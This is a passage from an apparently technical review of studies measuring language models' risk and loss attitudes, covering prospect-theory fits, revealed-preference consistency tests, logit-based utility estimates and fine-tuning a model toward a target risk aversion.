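Jia and colleagues conclude that the models are broadly human-like in that they are averse to risk and loss and, except for GPT-4 Turbo, tend to overweight small probabilities. The risk aversion is large in all three models, given that the gamble has an expected value of 10 dollars.

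Claude's λ of 6.32 is not a very reliable estimate. Nearly all of its runs gave an exponent of about 0.695. At that exponent, naming row 4 in the third list gives a λ of 2.97, and naming row 6 gives 9.15. Jia and colleagues recorded almost the same lowest and highest values for Claude (2.97 and 9.16), so its answers fell in rows 4 to 6. The row 6 estimate is the midpoint of an interval from 4.8 to 13.5, and the average depends heavily on it. Claude's λ also dropped to 2.6 when the prompt described a person with random demographic traits.

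Asking for a single row number also hides inconsistent choices, because even a model that would have switched back and forth if it had answered row by row gets one switching point. In this format, a model that names the middle row, 7, in both of the first two lists without weighing any gamble also gets α of about 0.62 and γ of about 0.71, which are close to the human sample's values. Running the rows in the opposite order would reveal this habit.

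Ross and colleagues gave models prompts with one gamble and seven sure amounts, each to be accepted or rejected, and repeated each of 56 such settings 100 times. A model passed if more than 80% of its answers switched between accepting and rejecting in an orderly way. Of nine models, only GPT-4 (June 2023) and GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) passed. Gemini 1.0 Pro failed, although Jia and colleagues had obtained an ordinary-looking λ of 2.33 for it.

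The two studies disagree about GPT-4 Turbo. Ross and colleagues found that it did not distort probabilities for gains and was less risk-averse than the students in the 1992 study, whose exponent was 0.88. Their results imply that it values a 50% chance of 20 dollars at more than 9 dollars, while Jia and colleagues' averages imply less than 4. Ross and colleagues' prompt stated each gamble's expected value, which may explain much of the gap by making it easy to switch near that number. The tasks also differed in other ways, and neither team ran the other's version.

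Ross and colleagues found that on losses, GPT-4 was risk-averse, while GPT-4 Turbo was risk-seeking, as people are, and distorted probabilities more strongly than people do. GPT-4 Turbo was also less reliable on losses, sometimes making riskier choices than its stated strategy called for. Both models showed weaker loss aversion than the students.

The fitted curves match the certainty equivalents closely, with an R² of 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.92 for GPT-4 Turbo. On this kind of data, a high R² is weak evidence for prospect theory, because any sensible chooser values large gains highly and large losses very negatively. For the four gambles of the fourfold pattern, expected value alone predicts the 1992 students' answers with an R² of 0.96, even though their answers to all four depart from expected value in the way prospect theory describes.

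### Where prospect theory fails to fit

Wang and colleagues asked whether prospect theory describes the models' choices at all before interpreting the parameters. They used the Vietnamese lists with payoffs about twice as large, asked for a choice in each of the 35 rows separately and in random order, and repeated every row 256 times at a temperature of 0.7. They judged the fit by two measures:

- The mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted and the actual share of answers that picked the safer option. They required 0.20 or less.
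- McFadden's R² compares the likelihood of the observed choices under the formula with their likelihood under coin tossing. It is 0 if the formula does no better than the coin. They required at least 0.10.

The second threshold is low. At 0.10, the formula assigns the model's actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 54%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

| Model | α | λ | γ | Mean absolute error | McFadden's R² | Passes |
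|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.09 | no |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.13 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 0.12 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.07 | no |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.23 | yes |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.23 | yes |

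The first five are small open-weight models from 2024, and the last two are commercial models from 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that prospect theory fits some models and not others, and that it fits larger ones better. The evidence for the first conclusion is strong. The evidence for the second is weak, because the only family with several sizes, Qwen2.5, passes at 7 and 32 billion parameters and fails at 14.

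Passing can also mean very little, because the fitted parameters may describe a chooser who ignores the prize. Qwen2.5 7B has the smallest error of all, so its predicted shares are close to the real ones. But with its fitted parameters, the formula predicts that it takes the safer option 67% of the time in both the first and last rows of list 1, even though the long shot's prize rises from 68 to 1,700 dollars. In the last row, the long shot has an expected value of 174.50 dollars, against 19 for the safe option.

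Loss aversion is the least stable parameter. It is estimated in only seven of the 35 rows, and three of the seven estimates sit at 0.01 or 4.00, evidently the limits of the search. An estimate at a limit means that a value beyond it would have fit better. Wang and colleagues flag the two low values as irregular, but GPT-5 Mini's 4.00 deserves the same caution even though the model passes both tests. The 95% intervals are often narrow (1.13 to 1.30 for Qwen2.5 32B) because Wang and colleagues computed them by simulating new choices from the fitted formula. Such intervals measure sampling noise, assuming the formula is right.

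The values of α look more orderly, between 0.43 and 0.60, and Wang and colleagues read them as consistent risk aversion. Some of this apparent risk aversion is probably noise, because their choice rule fixes the sensitivity s at 1. In the first row of list 1, the safe option has an expected value of 19 dollars and the other 11.30, so under this rule a risk-neutral model picks the safe option 99.95% of the time. If a risk-neutral but erratic model picks it 80% of the time, fitting the rule to that share requires lowering α to about 0.52, assuming undistorted probabilities.

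Wang and colleagues told the open-weight models to answer without reasoning. They let GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but told them not to calculate expected values. They wanted quick, intuitive answers like those experimenters ask people for, so their results are weak evidence of how a capable model chooses between gambles without these restrictions.

### Words in place of probabilities

Wang and colleagues also measured what probabilities the models assign to phrases such as "likely" and "unlikely". They had the models choose between a stated chance of winning 100 dollars and a chance of the same prize described by one of these phrases, and varied the stated chance from 5% to 95% to find the point where the model chose each option half the time. The table gives the resulting percentages for four of the 14 phrases, next to human readings from Belem and colleagues.

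| Phrase | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95 | 88 | 97 | 83 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| likely | 80 | 42 | 58 | 5 | 42 | 65 | 50 | 46 |
| possible | 60 | 36 | 52 | 5 | 38 | 55 | 4 | 4 |
| unlikely | 25 | 33 | 38 | 20 | 19 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Wang and colleagues describe these readings as roughly human, which overstates the match in the middle of the scale, where every model values "likely" far below 80% and Qwen2.5 7B ranks it below "unlikely". A reading under 5% means the model chose a stated 5% chance over the phrase at least half the time. GPT-5 Mini did so for "possible", which looks more like a preference for a stated number over a vague word than a belief about probability.

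They then put the phrases into the original lists for the five open-weight models, choosing a pair of phrases for each pair of probabilities and rescaling the two readings to add up to 100%. The phrases described the safer option, the riskier one or both, depending on which of the four rounds was being run. The exponent of Qwen2.5 32B stayed between 0.56 and 0.65, close to its original 0.60. Its λ, originally 1.21, was 1.34, 0.95, 2.01 and 1.82 in the four rounds. For Mistral 7B, λ went from 0.57 to 0.01 in the first two rounds, 2.26 in the third and 0.27 in the fourth. Which models met the fit thresholds also changed. Qwen2.5 32B failed one of the thresholds in the third round and both in the fourth, while Qwen2.5 14B, which had failed with numbers, passed in both rounds.

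Wang and colleagues attribute the change in parameters to the wording, because the phrases should carry the same probabilities as the numbers they replaced. For several models, the phrases did not. With Qwen2.5 32B, the phrases that replaced 10% and 90% were "somewhat likely" and "almost certain", which rescale to 32% and 68% by that model's own readings. For Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the phrase that replaced 10% rescales to 26% and 22% respectively. These models therefore faced quite different gambles from the original ones. Entering the rescaled probabilities in the formula corrects for this only if the readings are accurate and the formula is right. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B had closely matched phrases, and their parameters also changed, but neither gives a sound baseline, because the formula describes the 7B model as ignoring the prize and did not fit the 14B model.

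### Nearly neutral choices in 2026

The most recent evidence suggests that language models are much less loss-averse than people. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested nine models in June 2026, all released between 2024 and 2026. Each model completed 30 runs of 90 choices between a coin flip and a sure amount, with stakes of £0.20 to £12 and a separate prompt for each choice. A third of the flips mixed a gain with a loss, a third offered only gains and a third only losses. The prompt did not forbid calculation.

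Most models largely followed expected value. Five (Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano) gambled 94% to nearly 100% of the time when the gamble's expected value was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B followed expected value less closely. GPT-4o mini took 54% of the gambles that were worth less than the sure amount, and Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled in either case. When the two options had the same expected value, eight of the nine models mostly took the sure amount.

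Prospect theory still fitted better than expected value or expected utility for all nine models, as measured by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Marks and Vollberg also tried a formula based on the models' own ratings of how outcomes would feel. It beat prospect theory here only for Llama 4 Maverick, whose choices no formula fitted well. Their version of prospect theory has no probability weighting, which they could not have estimated from coin flips alone. As the 7-dollar example shows, any distortion of the 50% chance would appear as curvature.

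The next table gives λ from the mixed gambles and McFadden's R² for all 90 choices. Marks and Vollberg compute R² against a model's overall rate of gambling, so their values are not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues'. The last column uses Marks and Vollberg's parameters to calculate the smallest prize for which the model would accept a coin flip that could lose £5.

| Model | McFadden's R² | λ | Prize needed to risk £5 |
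|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.81 | 1.03 | £5.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 1.08 | £5.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.71 | 1.04 | £5.63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.66 | 1.08 | £5.20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.65 | 1.05 | £5.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 1.19 | £5.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.25 | 1.03 | £5.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.88 | £2.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.13 | 1.59 | £8.68 |

The lowest and highest values of λ, 0.88 and 1.59, come from the two models whose choices the formula fits worst. The other seven values lie between 1.03 and 1.19. An expected-value maximiser accepts the gamble for any prize above £5, while the 1992 medians imply a minimum prize of about £12.60.

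#### How the same amounts are said to feel

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how winning or losing each amount would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When each amount came in its own prompt, the ratings were strongly curved, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37, and eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −26. In the human study that Marks and Vollberg copied, people rated gains and losses about equally intensely. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model without post-training, showed the same asymmetry as the other models in an earlier run with slightly different wording, so post-training is probably not the only cause.

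The curvature nearly vanished when GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the amounts in a single prompt. Their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and the advantage for gains disappeared in GPT-5 nano and reversed in Kimi K2.5. Marks and Vollberg attribute this to comparison, since a model can space its ratings evenly when it sees the other amounts. GPT-5 nano did something simpler in 25 of its 30 runs, returning the rounded amount as its rating, such as +12 for winning £12. The curve also straightened in an intermediate condition, where the models saw their own earlier ratings and the answer format did not change.

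The ratings predicted the choices poorly. A formula that valued each option by a run's own ratings fitted worse than a money-based formula in most cases. It did better for Kimi K2.5 when that model could see its earlier ratings, but it still fitted worse than prospect-theory curves fitted to each run separately. The isolated ratings suggested that gains would matter more than losses, but the choices weighted the two almost equally.

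### Why a better fit does not show loss aversion

Prospect theory includes expected value as a special case (α = λ = γ = 1), so it can fit any set of choices at least as well. Model comparisons penalize its extra parameters, but the penalty is small when there are thousands of choices. Prospect theory will therefore score better than expected value whenever the choices contain a regular pattern that its formula can reproduce, whatever the cause of the pattern.

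A second task by Marks and Vollberg shows how this happens. GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 decided whether to buy a stock that would rise by one percentage or fall by another with equal probability. In three of the six combinations of model and presentation, the choices were identical. The model bought whenever the possible rise was larger than the fall and declined otherwise. The rise and the fall were equal in 184 of 1,350 choices. Buying and declining have the same expected value in those cases, so expected value correctly predicts only the other 86% of choices. Prospect theory predicts 100% with λ = 1.106. If value is linear, any λ between 1 and about 1.11 does equally well, because the closest unequal amounts, such as 9% and 10%, differ by about 11%. Prospect theory does better only because it predicts that the model will decline when the rise and the fall are equal. Marks and Vollberg therefore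 do not interpret λ where choices are this regular.

Turning down break-even bets can also explain much of the first task's results. The amounts there jump from £5 to £6, so a model that needs a gain of £5.13 to risk losing £5 makes the same choices about that loss as one that needs £5.63, or as an expected-value maximiser that turns down break-even bets. A fairer comparison would give the expected-value model its own parameter for ties.

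Erratic choices can also produce a λ above 1. Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble 32% of the time when it was worth more than the sure amount and 23% when it was worth less, so it hardly responded to the amounts and mostly avoided gambling. The formula has no term for a general reluctance to gamble, and a high λ is one of the few ways the fit can account for it. The negative R² means the fitted formula still predicts the choices worse than the model's overall rate of gambling does.

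Gambles with only losses, however many there are, cannot separate loss aversion (λ) from how steadily the model chooses (s). The logit rule multiplies the value difference between the options by s, and when every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies it too, so the choices depend only on s × λ. For example, with linear value, a 50% chance of losing 10 is worse than a sure loss of 4 by λ, so the model takes the gamble with probability 1 / (1 + e^(s·λ)). That is 12% both for a loss-averse but erratic chooser (λ = 2, s = 1) and for a loss-neutral but steadier one (λ = 1, s = 2). If a researcher fits all gambles together with one s, λ also absorbs any difference between how steadily the model chooses among losses and among gains. For Kimi K2.5, λ is 1.05 from the mixed gambles alone and 1.07 from all of them, though the second fit also used one exponent instead of two. The distortion is small here,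 but it could be much larger in a model that handles losses badly.

### Comparing λ between studies

Even a λ estimated from mixed gambles means little without the exponent fitted with it. The estimates can be compared by the smallest prize needed to accept a coin flip that could lose 5 (dollars or pounds).

| Study | Models | Design | λ | Prize needed to risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Opus (2023–24) | Three lists, one switching row named in each | 1.48, 2.33, 6.32 | 13, 27, 72 |
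| Ross and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo (2023–24) | Seven sure amounts against each gamble, expected value stated | Below the students' 2.25 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Five open-weight models (2024), GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | The same three lists row by row, no calculation of expected value | 0.01 to 4.00, three of seven at a limit | 7 for Qwen2.5 32B, 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Marks and Vollberg | Nine models (2024–26) | Coin flips against sure amounts | 0.88 to 1.59 | 5.1 to 5.6 for seven of nine |

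GPT-4 Turbo's parameters in Jia and colleagues' study imply that it would risk 5 only for a prize of about 13, slightly more than the 12.60 that the 1992 medians imply. Its λ of 1.48 is well below the 1992 median of 2.25, but its exponent is 0.40, at which larger winnings add little value.

The low values in Marks and Vollberg's study are harder to attribute to the design. The possible win in their mixed gambles ranged from about half the possible loss to three times as much, so a model that accepted only wins at least twice the loss, as the typical student in the 1992 study did, would have turned down many favourable bets. Only Llama 4 Maverick came near that ratio, and none of the money-based formulas fits its choices.

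## Tests of whether a model's choices fit any utility function

Researchers can fit a formula to almost any set of choices, so it makes sense to check first whether any stable utility function could have produced them. If none could, the fitted parameters do not describe a preference. Economists test this by looking for contradictions between choices, which does not require a formula for utility.

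### Contradictions between choices

Suppose someone has 100 points to divide between two assets, and a coin flip decides which one pays out. In the first round, a dollar of asset A costs 1 point and a dollar of asset B costs 2, and the person buys 20 dollars of A and 40 of B. In the second round the prices swap, and the person buys 40 dollars of A and 20 of B. The first choice implies that the person prefers 20 of A and 40 of B to 40 of A and 20 of B, because they could have bought 40 of A and 20 of B for only 80 points. By the same reasoning, the second choice implies the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with money can explain both.

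The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out all such contradictions, including those that run through several choices. Afriat showed in 1967 that a well-behaved utility function can explain a set of choices if and only if the choices satisfy GARP. Few people satisfy it over many rounds. In the data behind *GARP-EFM* (2026), only 20 of 154 consumers did so over 50 budgets. Researchers therefore also measure the size of the violations, usually with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which is the largest share of each budget at which the contradictions disappear. The CCEI is 1 for a chooser without violations and 0.8 in the example, because the rejected bundle cost 80 of the 100 points.

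GARP is a weaker requirement than expected utility. A chooser can satisfy GARP while giving the better outcome more weight than its probability, or while putting all 100 points into asset A whatever the prices. A high score also doesn't show that the chooser reasons. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* makes this point about a roundworm, whose food choices fit the same theory.

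### GPT-3.5 in 2023

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this kind of task to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two risky assets in each of 25 rounds with random prices. They repeated the run 100 times at a temperature of 0 and gave the same tasks to a representative sample of Americans.

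The model violated GARP in only 5 of the 100 runs, and its average CCEI was 0.998, compared with 0.980 for people. The test could detect careless choice, since 99.9% of simulated participants who chose at random violated GARP. The model also bought less of an asset when its price rose, and did so more regularly than people did.

Chen and colleagues then fitted a utility function with an exponent α and a weight on the better of the two outcomes. GPT's exponent was 0.49 and its weight 0.51, close to the true probability of 0.5. For people, the values were 0.34 and 0.62. Both sets of parameters imply nearly the same certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of 20 dollars, about 5.0 dollars for GPT and 4.8 for people.

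GPT's exponent probably does not describe an attitude to risk, because the model's choices produced almost the same estimates in three tasks that involved no gamble. In these tasks, it divided points between money now and money in a month, between itself and a stranger, and between meat and tomatoes. Across all four tasks, GPT's exponents ranged from 0.47 to 0.52 and its weights from 0.50 to 0.51, while people's exponents ranged from 0.33 to 0.98.

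A habit of dividing points in proportion to the two rates in the prompt would explain this. If one point buys 60 cents of A or 40 cents of B, a model with this habit would put 60 points into A and 40 into B, exactly as a chooser with square-root utility and equal weights would. Chen and colleagues did not test for the habit, but it would produce high consistency, an exponent near 0.5 and the same result for tomatoes as for risky assets.

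The model's consistency depended on the format of the prompt. The original prompt stated prices in the form "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues restated them as "Y points = 1 unit" and left the budgets unchanged, the average CCEI in the risk task fell to 0.901, and the model's purchases almost stopped responding to prices. When they had the model choose among 11 preset allocations instead of dividing the budget freely, the average fell to 0.843. People also became less consistent in both versions, but by less. Raising the temperature to 1 hardly changed the CCEI of the valid answers, but it made nearly 10% of answers unusable.

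### Output scores as utilities

A language model's preferences can also be read from inside the model. Before producing each word, the model computes a score, known as a logit, for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. It then samples the next token with a probability that depends on these scores. If u is the score and τ the temperature, the probability of token i is

P(i) = e^(u_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(u_j/τ)

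For two answers A and B, the sum cancels and the odds depend only on the gap between the scores:

P(A)/P(B) = e^((u_A − u_B)/τ)

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use the fact that this formula also appears in the random utility model, a standard economic model of noisy choice. In that model, each option has a fixed utility u_i plus a random shock τε_i, drawn anew for every choice, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. The ε_i are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below z is exp(−e^(−z)).

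The proof has three steps:

- Hold the shock of option i fixed at ε. Option j loses to i if its own shock is below (u_i − u_j)/τ + ε, which has a probability of exp(−e^(−ε) · e^((u_j − u_i)/τ)).
- Multiply these probabilities for all the rival options, which is legitimate because the shocks are independent.
- Average the product over all possible values of ε. With t = e^(−ε), the average becomes the integral of e^(−Kt) from zero to infinity, where K is the sum of e^((u_j − u_i)/τ) over all options, including i itself. The integral equals 1/K, which is the sampling formula.

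For example, suppose a model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.2, and all other tokens have negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the odds are e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1, so the model answers A 69% of the time. It answers A 83% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 60% of the time at 2. The temperature changes how often the lower-scored answer appears, but the score gap is still 0.8.

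The equivalence holds for any set of scores, even those of an untrained model, so it is not evidence that a model has preferences. Scores always rank the options within a single prompt, but they depend on the entire prompt, including the order of the options and the other items on the menu. They represent a preference only if the gap between two options' scores stays the same when such irrelevant features change. Buchanan and Foster tested whether it does.

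### The portfolio task

Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between two investment portfolios and answer with a single letter. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns spread around their average. In one choice, the first portfolio had an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the second had an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. For open-weight models, whose internal computations anyone can inspect, Buchanan and Foster directly read the scores the model assigned to the two letters. For commercial models, they estimated the probability of each letter from repeated answers.

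They assumed that the utility of a return x is x − βx². Its average depends only on the expected return μ and the standard deviation σ:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

A positive β means risk aversion, and a chooser with β = 0 maximises the expected return. In the menu above, μ² + σ² is 125 for the safer portfolio and 544 for the riskier one, so the riskier portfolio is better when β is below 7/419, or about 0.017. A second parameter, κ, converts a difference in utility into a difference in scores, so κ/τ serves as the sensitivity s in the logit rule. A model with κ near zero chooses almost at random, whatever its β.

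Many models favor a particular letter or position, so Buchanan and Foster presented each menu a second time with the portfolios swapped. Suppose A's score minus B's is 1.5 when A is the safer portfolio and −0.5 when A is the riskier one. Half the difference between these two gaps, 1.0, is the corrected preference for the safer portfolio. Half their sum, 0.5, is the advantage of being labelled A. They used the corrected preference in every test except the test of position.

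### Six tests on twelve models

Each test checks one property that the scores should have if they represent a stable utility.

- **Completeness:** The model puts all its probability on the permitted letters. The index is the share that it puts there.
- **Reflexivity:** When A and B are the same portfolio, the model gives them equal probability. The index is 1 for an even split and 0.2 for a 90/10 split.
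- **Monotonicity:** The model prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.
- **Transitivity:** If the model prefers a to b and b to c in separate prompts, it also prefers a to c. Somebody who trades with an agent that violates this can lead it in a circle and take a little money at each step.
- **Continuity:** Suppose the model prefers a to b and b to c. If the researcher changes c into a in small steps, the model's preference should switch at some point from b to the changing portfolio.
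- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** A third portfolio that is worse than both others in return and risk should not change the odds between them. The index is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three.

Buchanan and Foster ran the tests in June 2026 on models that answered without reasoning first. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 and the two Llama 3.1 models date from 2024, and the others from 2025 and 2026.

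| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 1.48 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.009 |
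| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.004 |

All twelve models had perfect scores for monotonicity and continuity. Completeness was at least 0.96 except in the 8B and 70B Llama models, where it was 0.90 and 0.76. Transitivity was also high, although Claude Haiku 4.5 violated it in about one in seven of its chains of preferences. Some of those violations may be noise, because Buchanan and Foster estimated each preference from a limited number of sampled answers, so a close preference can be estimated in the wrong direction.

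#### Option position

Most models chose between two identical portfolios almost entirely by position or letter. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because they think it happens only when the portfolios are the same, but their appendix shows that position also affected choices between different portfolios. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open-weight models picked the same position before and after the portfolios swapped places. The models never did this when one portfolio was better in both return and risk. They did it in 42% of the pairs with about equal utility, and in 14% of the pairs in which the higher return came with higher risk. Those last pairs are the only ones where a risk attitude matters.

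#### A useless third option

Adding a portfolio that no sensible investor would choose changed the odds between the other two in every model. But the index exaggerates the differences between models, because it measures the change in scores, and a larger κ gives larger scores for the same preferences. Gemma 4 did worst, with an index of 0.12, which corresponds to a score change of about 2.7. Dividing by its κ makes that equivalent to about 1.8 percentage points of expected return. Llama 3.1 8B did best, with an index of 0.92, but its κ is so small that the same calculation gives about 4.2 percentage points. The conversion is rough because the index is an average over many menus, but it suggests the ranking of the models on this test is not very meaningful.

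Buchanan and Foster also say that the models with the strongest position bias show the largest violations of independence, and infer that both have a common cause. But the correlation between reflexivity and independence scores across the twelve pairs in the table is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a reflexivity of zero and one of the best independence scores, while Gemma 2 has high reflexivity and a poor independence score.

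### How risk-averse the models were

Every model had a positive β, from 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3. By the fitted formula, a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% is equivalent to a sure return of 7.1% for Qwen 3 8B and a sure loss of 1.3% for Ministral 3.

The estimates changed with the wording, though. Buchanan and Foster repeated the task with the open-weight models, once presenting the same menus as a compact list and once using slightly different sentences.

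| Model | β, original prompt | β, compact list | β, reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

When the same numbers appeared in a compact list, Gemma 4's risk attitude hardly changed, but Llama 3.1 8B went from strongly risk-averse to nearly risk-neutral. The two models with the highest β in the original prompt changed the most and also have the lowest κ. Since β is the ratio of a model's response to risk to its response to return, it is unreliable when the model barely responds to either. The finding that all twelve models are risk-averse is therefore well supported, but the evidence for their ranking by risk aversion is much weaker.

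The choice of menus affected the estimates of β less than the wording did. Buchanan and Foster had selected menus to make the estimates as precise as possible, and on these the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' score gaps. On randomly selected pairs of portfolios, it explained only 48% to 71%, but the estimates of β changed little.

### Training a model to a chosen risk attitude

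Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a specific β. For each training menu, they computed the utility difference between the two portfolios under the target β and multiplied it by κ to get the score gap that a chooser with that β would have. They then trained the model to bring its own score gap closer to that value. They made two versions, one almost risk-neutral and one moderately risk-averse, and tested them on new menus.

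| Measure | Original model | Target β = 0.0001 | Target β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured β | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Reflexivity | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Transitivity | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Independence | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The measured values are close to the targets, missing the first by about 13% and the second by about 1%, differences that matter little for choices between portfolios. Buchanan and Foster say both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors both lie just outside.

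Buchanan and Foster trained directly for the better consistency scores, which makes those scores less impressive. The full training objective also penalised the model for treating identical portfolios differently, for changing its odds when a dominated option appeared, and for making contradictory choices across three comparisons. An earlier version without these penalties still brought both models to the intended β, but the independence scores were only 0.36 for the nearly risk-neutral model and 0.59 for the other. A model can therefore learn a precise risk attitude while irrelevant options still easily change its choices.

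The experiment shows that training can set a model's risk attitude in one kind of task, when the training uses the same format as the measurement. It is not known whether the new attitude carries over to lotteries, insurance or decisions described in ordinary prose. A later section covers other training methods and methods that change a model's internal activations while it runs.

### Whether a lottery is worth the expected utility of its outcomes

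GARP and the six tests check whether a model's choices fit some stable utility function. Expected utility theory also restricts how that function values gambles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this requirement on 23 models released by the end of 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several Llama and Qwen models.

Mazeika and colleagues asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They presented each pair in both orders and usually collected ten answers per prompt. From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, using another random utility model with normally distributed shocks instead of Gumbel ones. Some of the options were lotteries, such as a 50% chance of 100 dollars and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices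 and compared it with the expected utility of its outcomes. For example, if 100 dollars has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of −1, the lottery's expected utility is 0. If the model's choices imply −0.4, the error is 0.4.

The average error was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The same trend appeared for events without stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models behave more like expected-utility maximisers as they become more capable.

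This result concerns how models combine probabilities and outcomes. It does not show whether they are risk-averse, because a model with square-root utility for money would pass the test perfectly, and so would a risk-neutral one. The result is evidence against strong probability distortion in the larger models, since prospect theory's decision weights would make the utility of a lottery differ from the expected utility of its outcomes. The error is smaller in larger models, but it may not be negligible even in the largest.

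The test also depends on the scale of the utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues infer from how often a model prefers one outcome to another. In expected utility theory, the scale comes from choices between gambles, and the two scales may differ. Buchanan and Foster's results are a reason for caution, because an irrelevant third option changed the strength of a preference much more readily than its direction.

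Mazeika and colleagues interpret position effects as a sign of indifference rather than simple bias. When GPT-4o had to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, but it always chose the money when the amount was 10,000 dollars and always chose the car when it was 1,000. They argue that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when the prompt does not allow it to say so. In support, they found that counting such answers as an even split between the two options made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

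If they are right, the low reflexivity scores in the portfolio task are not evidence of irrational preferences, because a chooser should be indifferent between identical portfolios. But the model is also indifferent between some options that differ. In a price list, a model that answers "A" throughout a range of sure amounts would appear to switch at one end of the range or the other, depending on which option comes first. Researchers can remove this error by averaging over both orders, but it still affects a user who asks once.

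### One-word answers

Buchanan and Foster's method needs a single-letter answer, because the letters' scores represent the whole choice only in that case. They compare such answers to fast, intuitive human judgments, and describe the result as the preference a model has by default, before it reasons. This default preference is relevant when a model answers directly, but many people now use models that reason at length before they act, and reasoning could lead them to a different choice.

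They checked this by asking four small open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing. β fell by almost half in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 and rose by about a quarter in Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B, but all four remained risk-averse. κ rose in all four, so their choices became less random, but the position bias also became stronger, and in Qwen 3 8B it reversed direction. Asking for an explanation did not make the choices more consistent, and it changed the measured risk attitude considerably. The result may not apply to larger models trained to reason.

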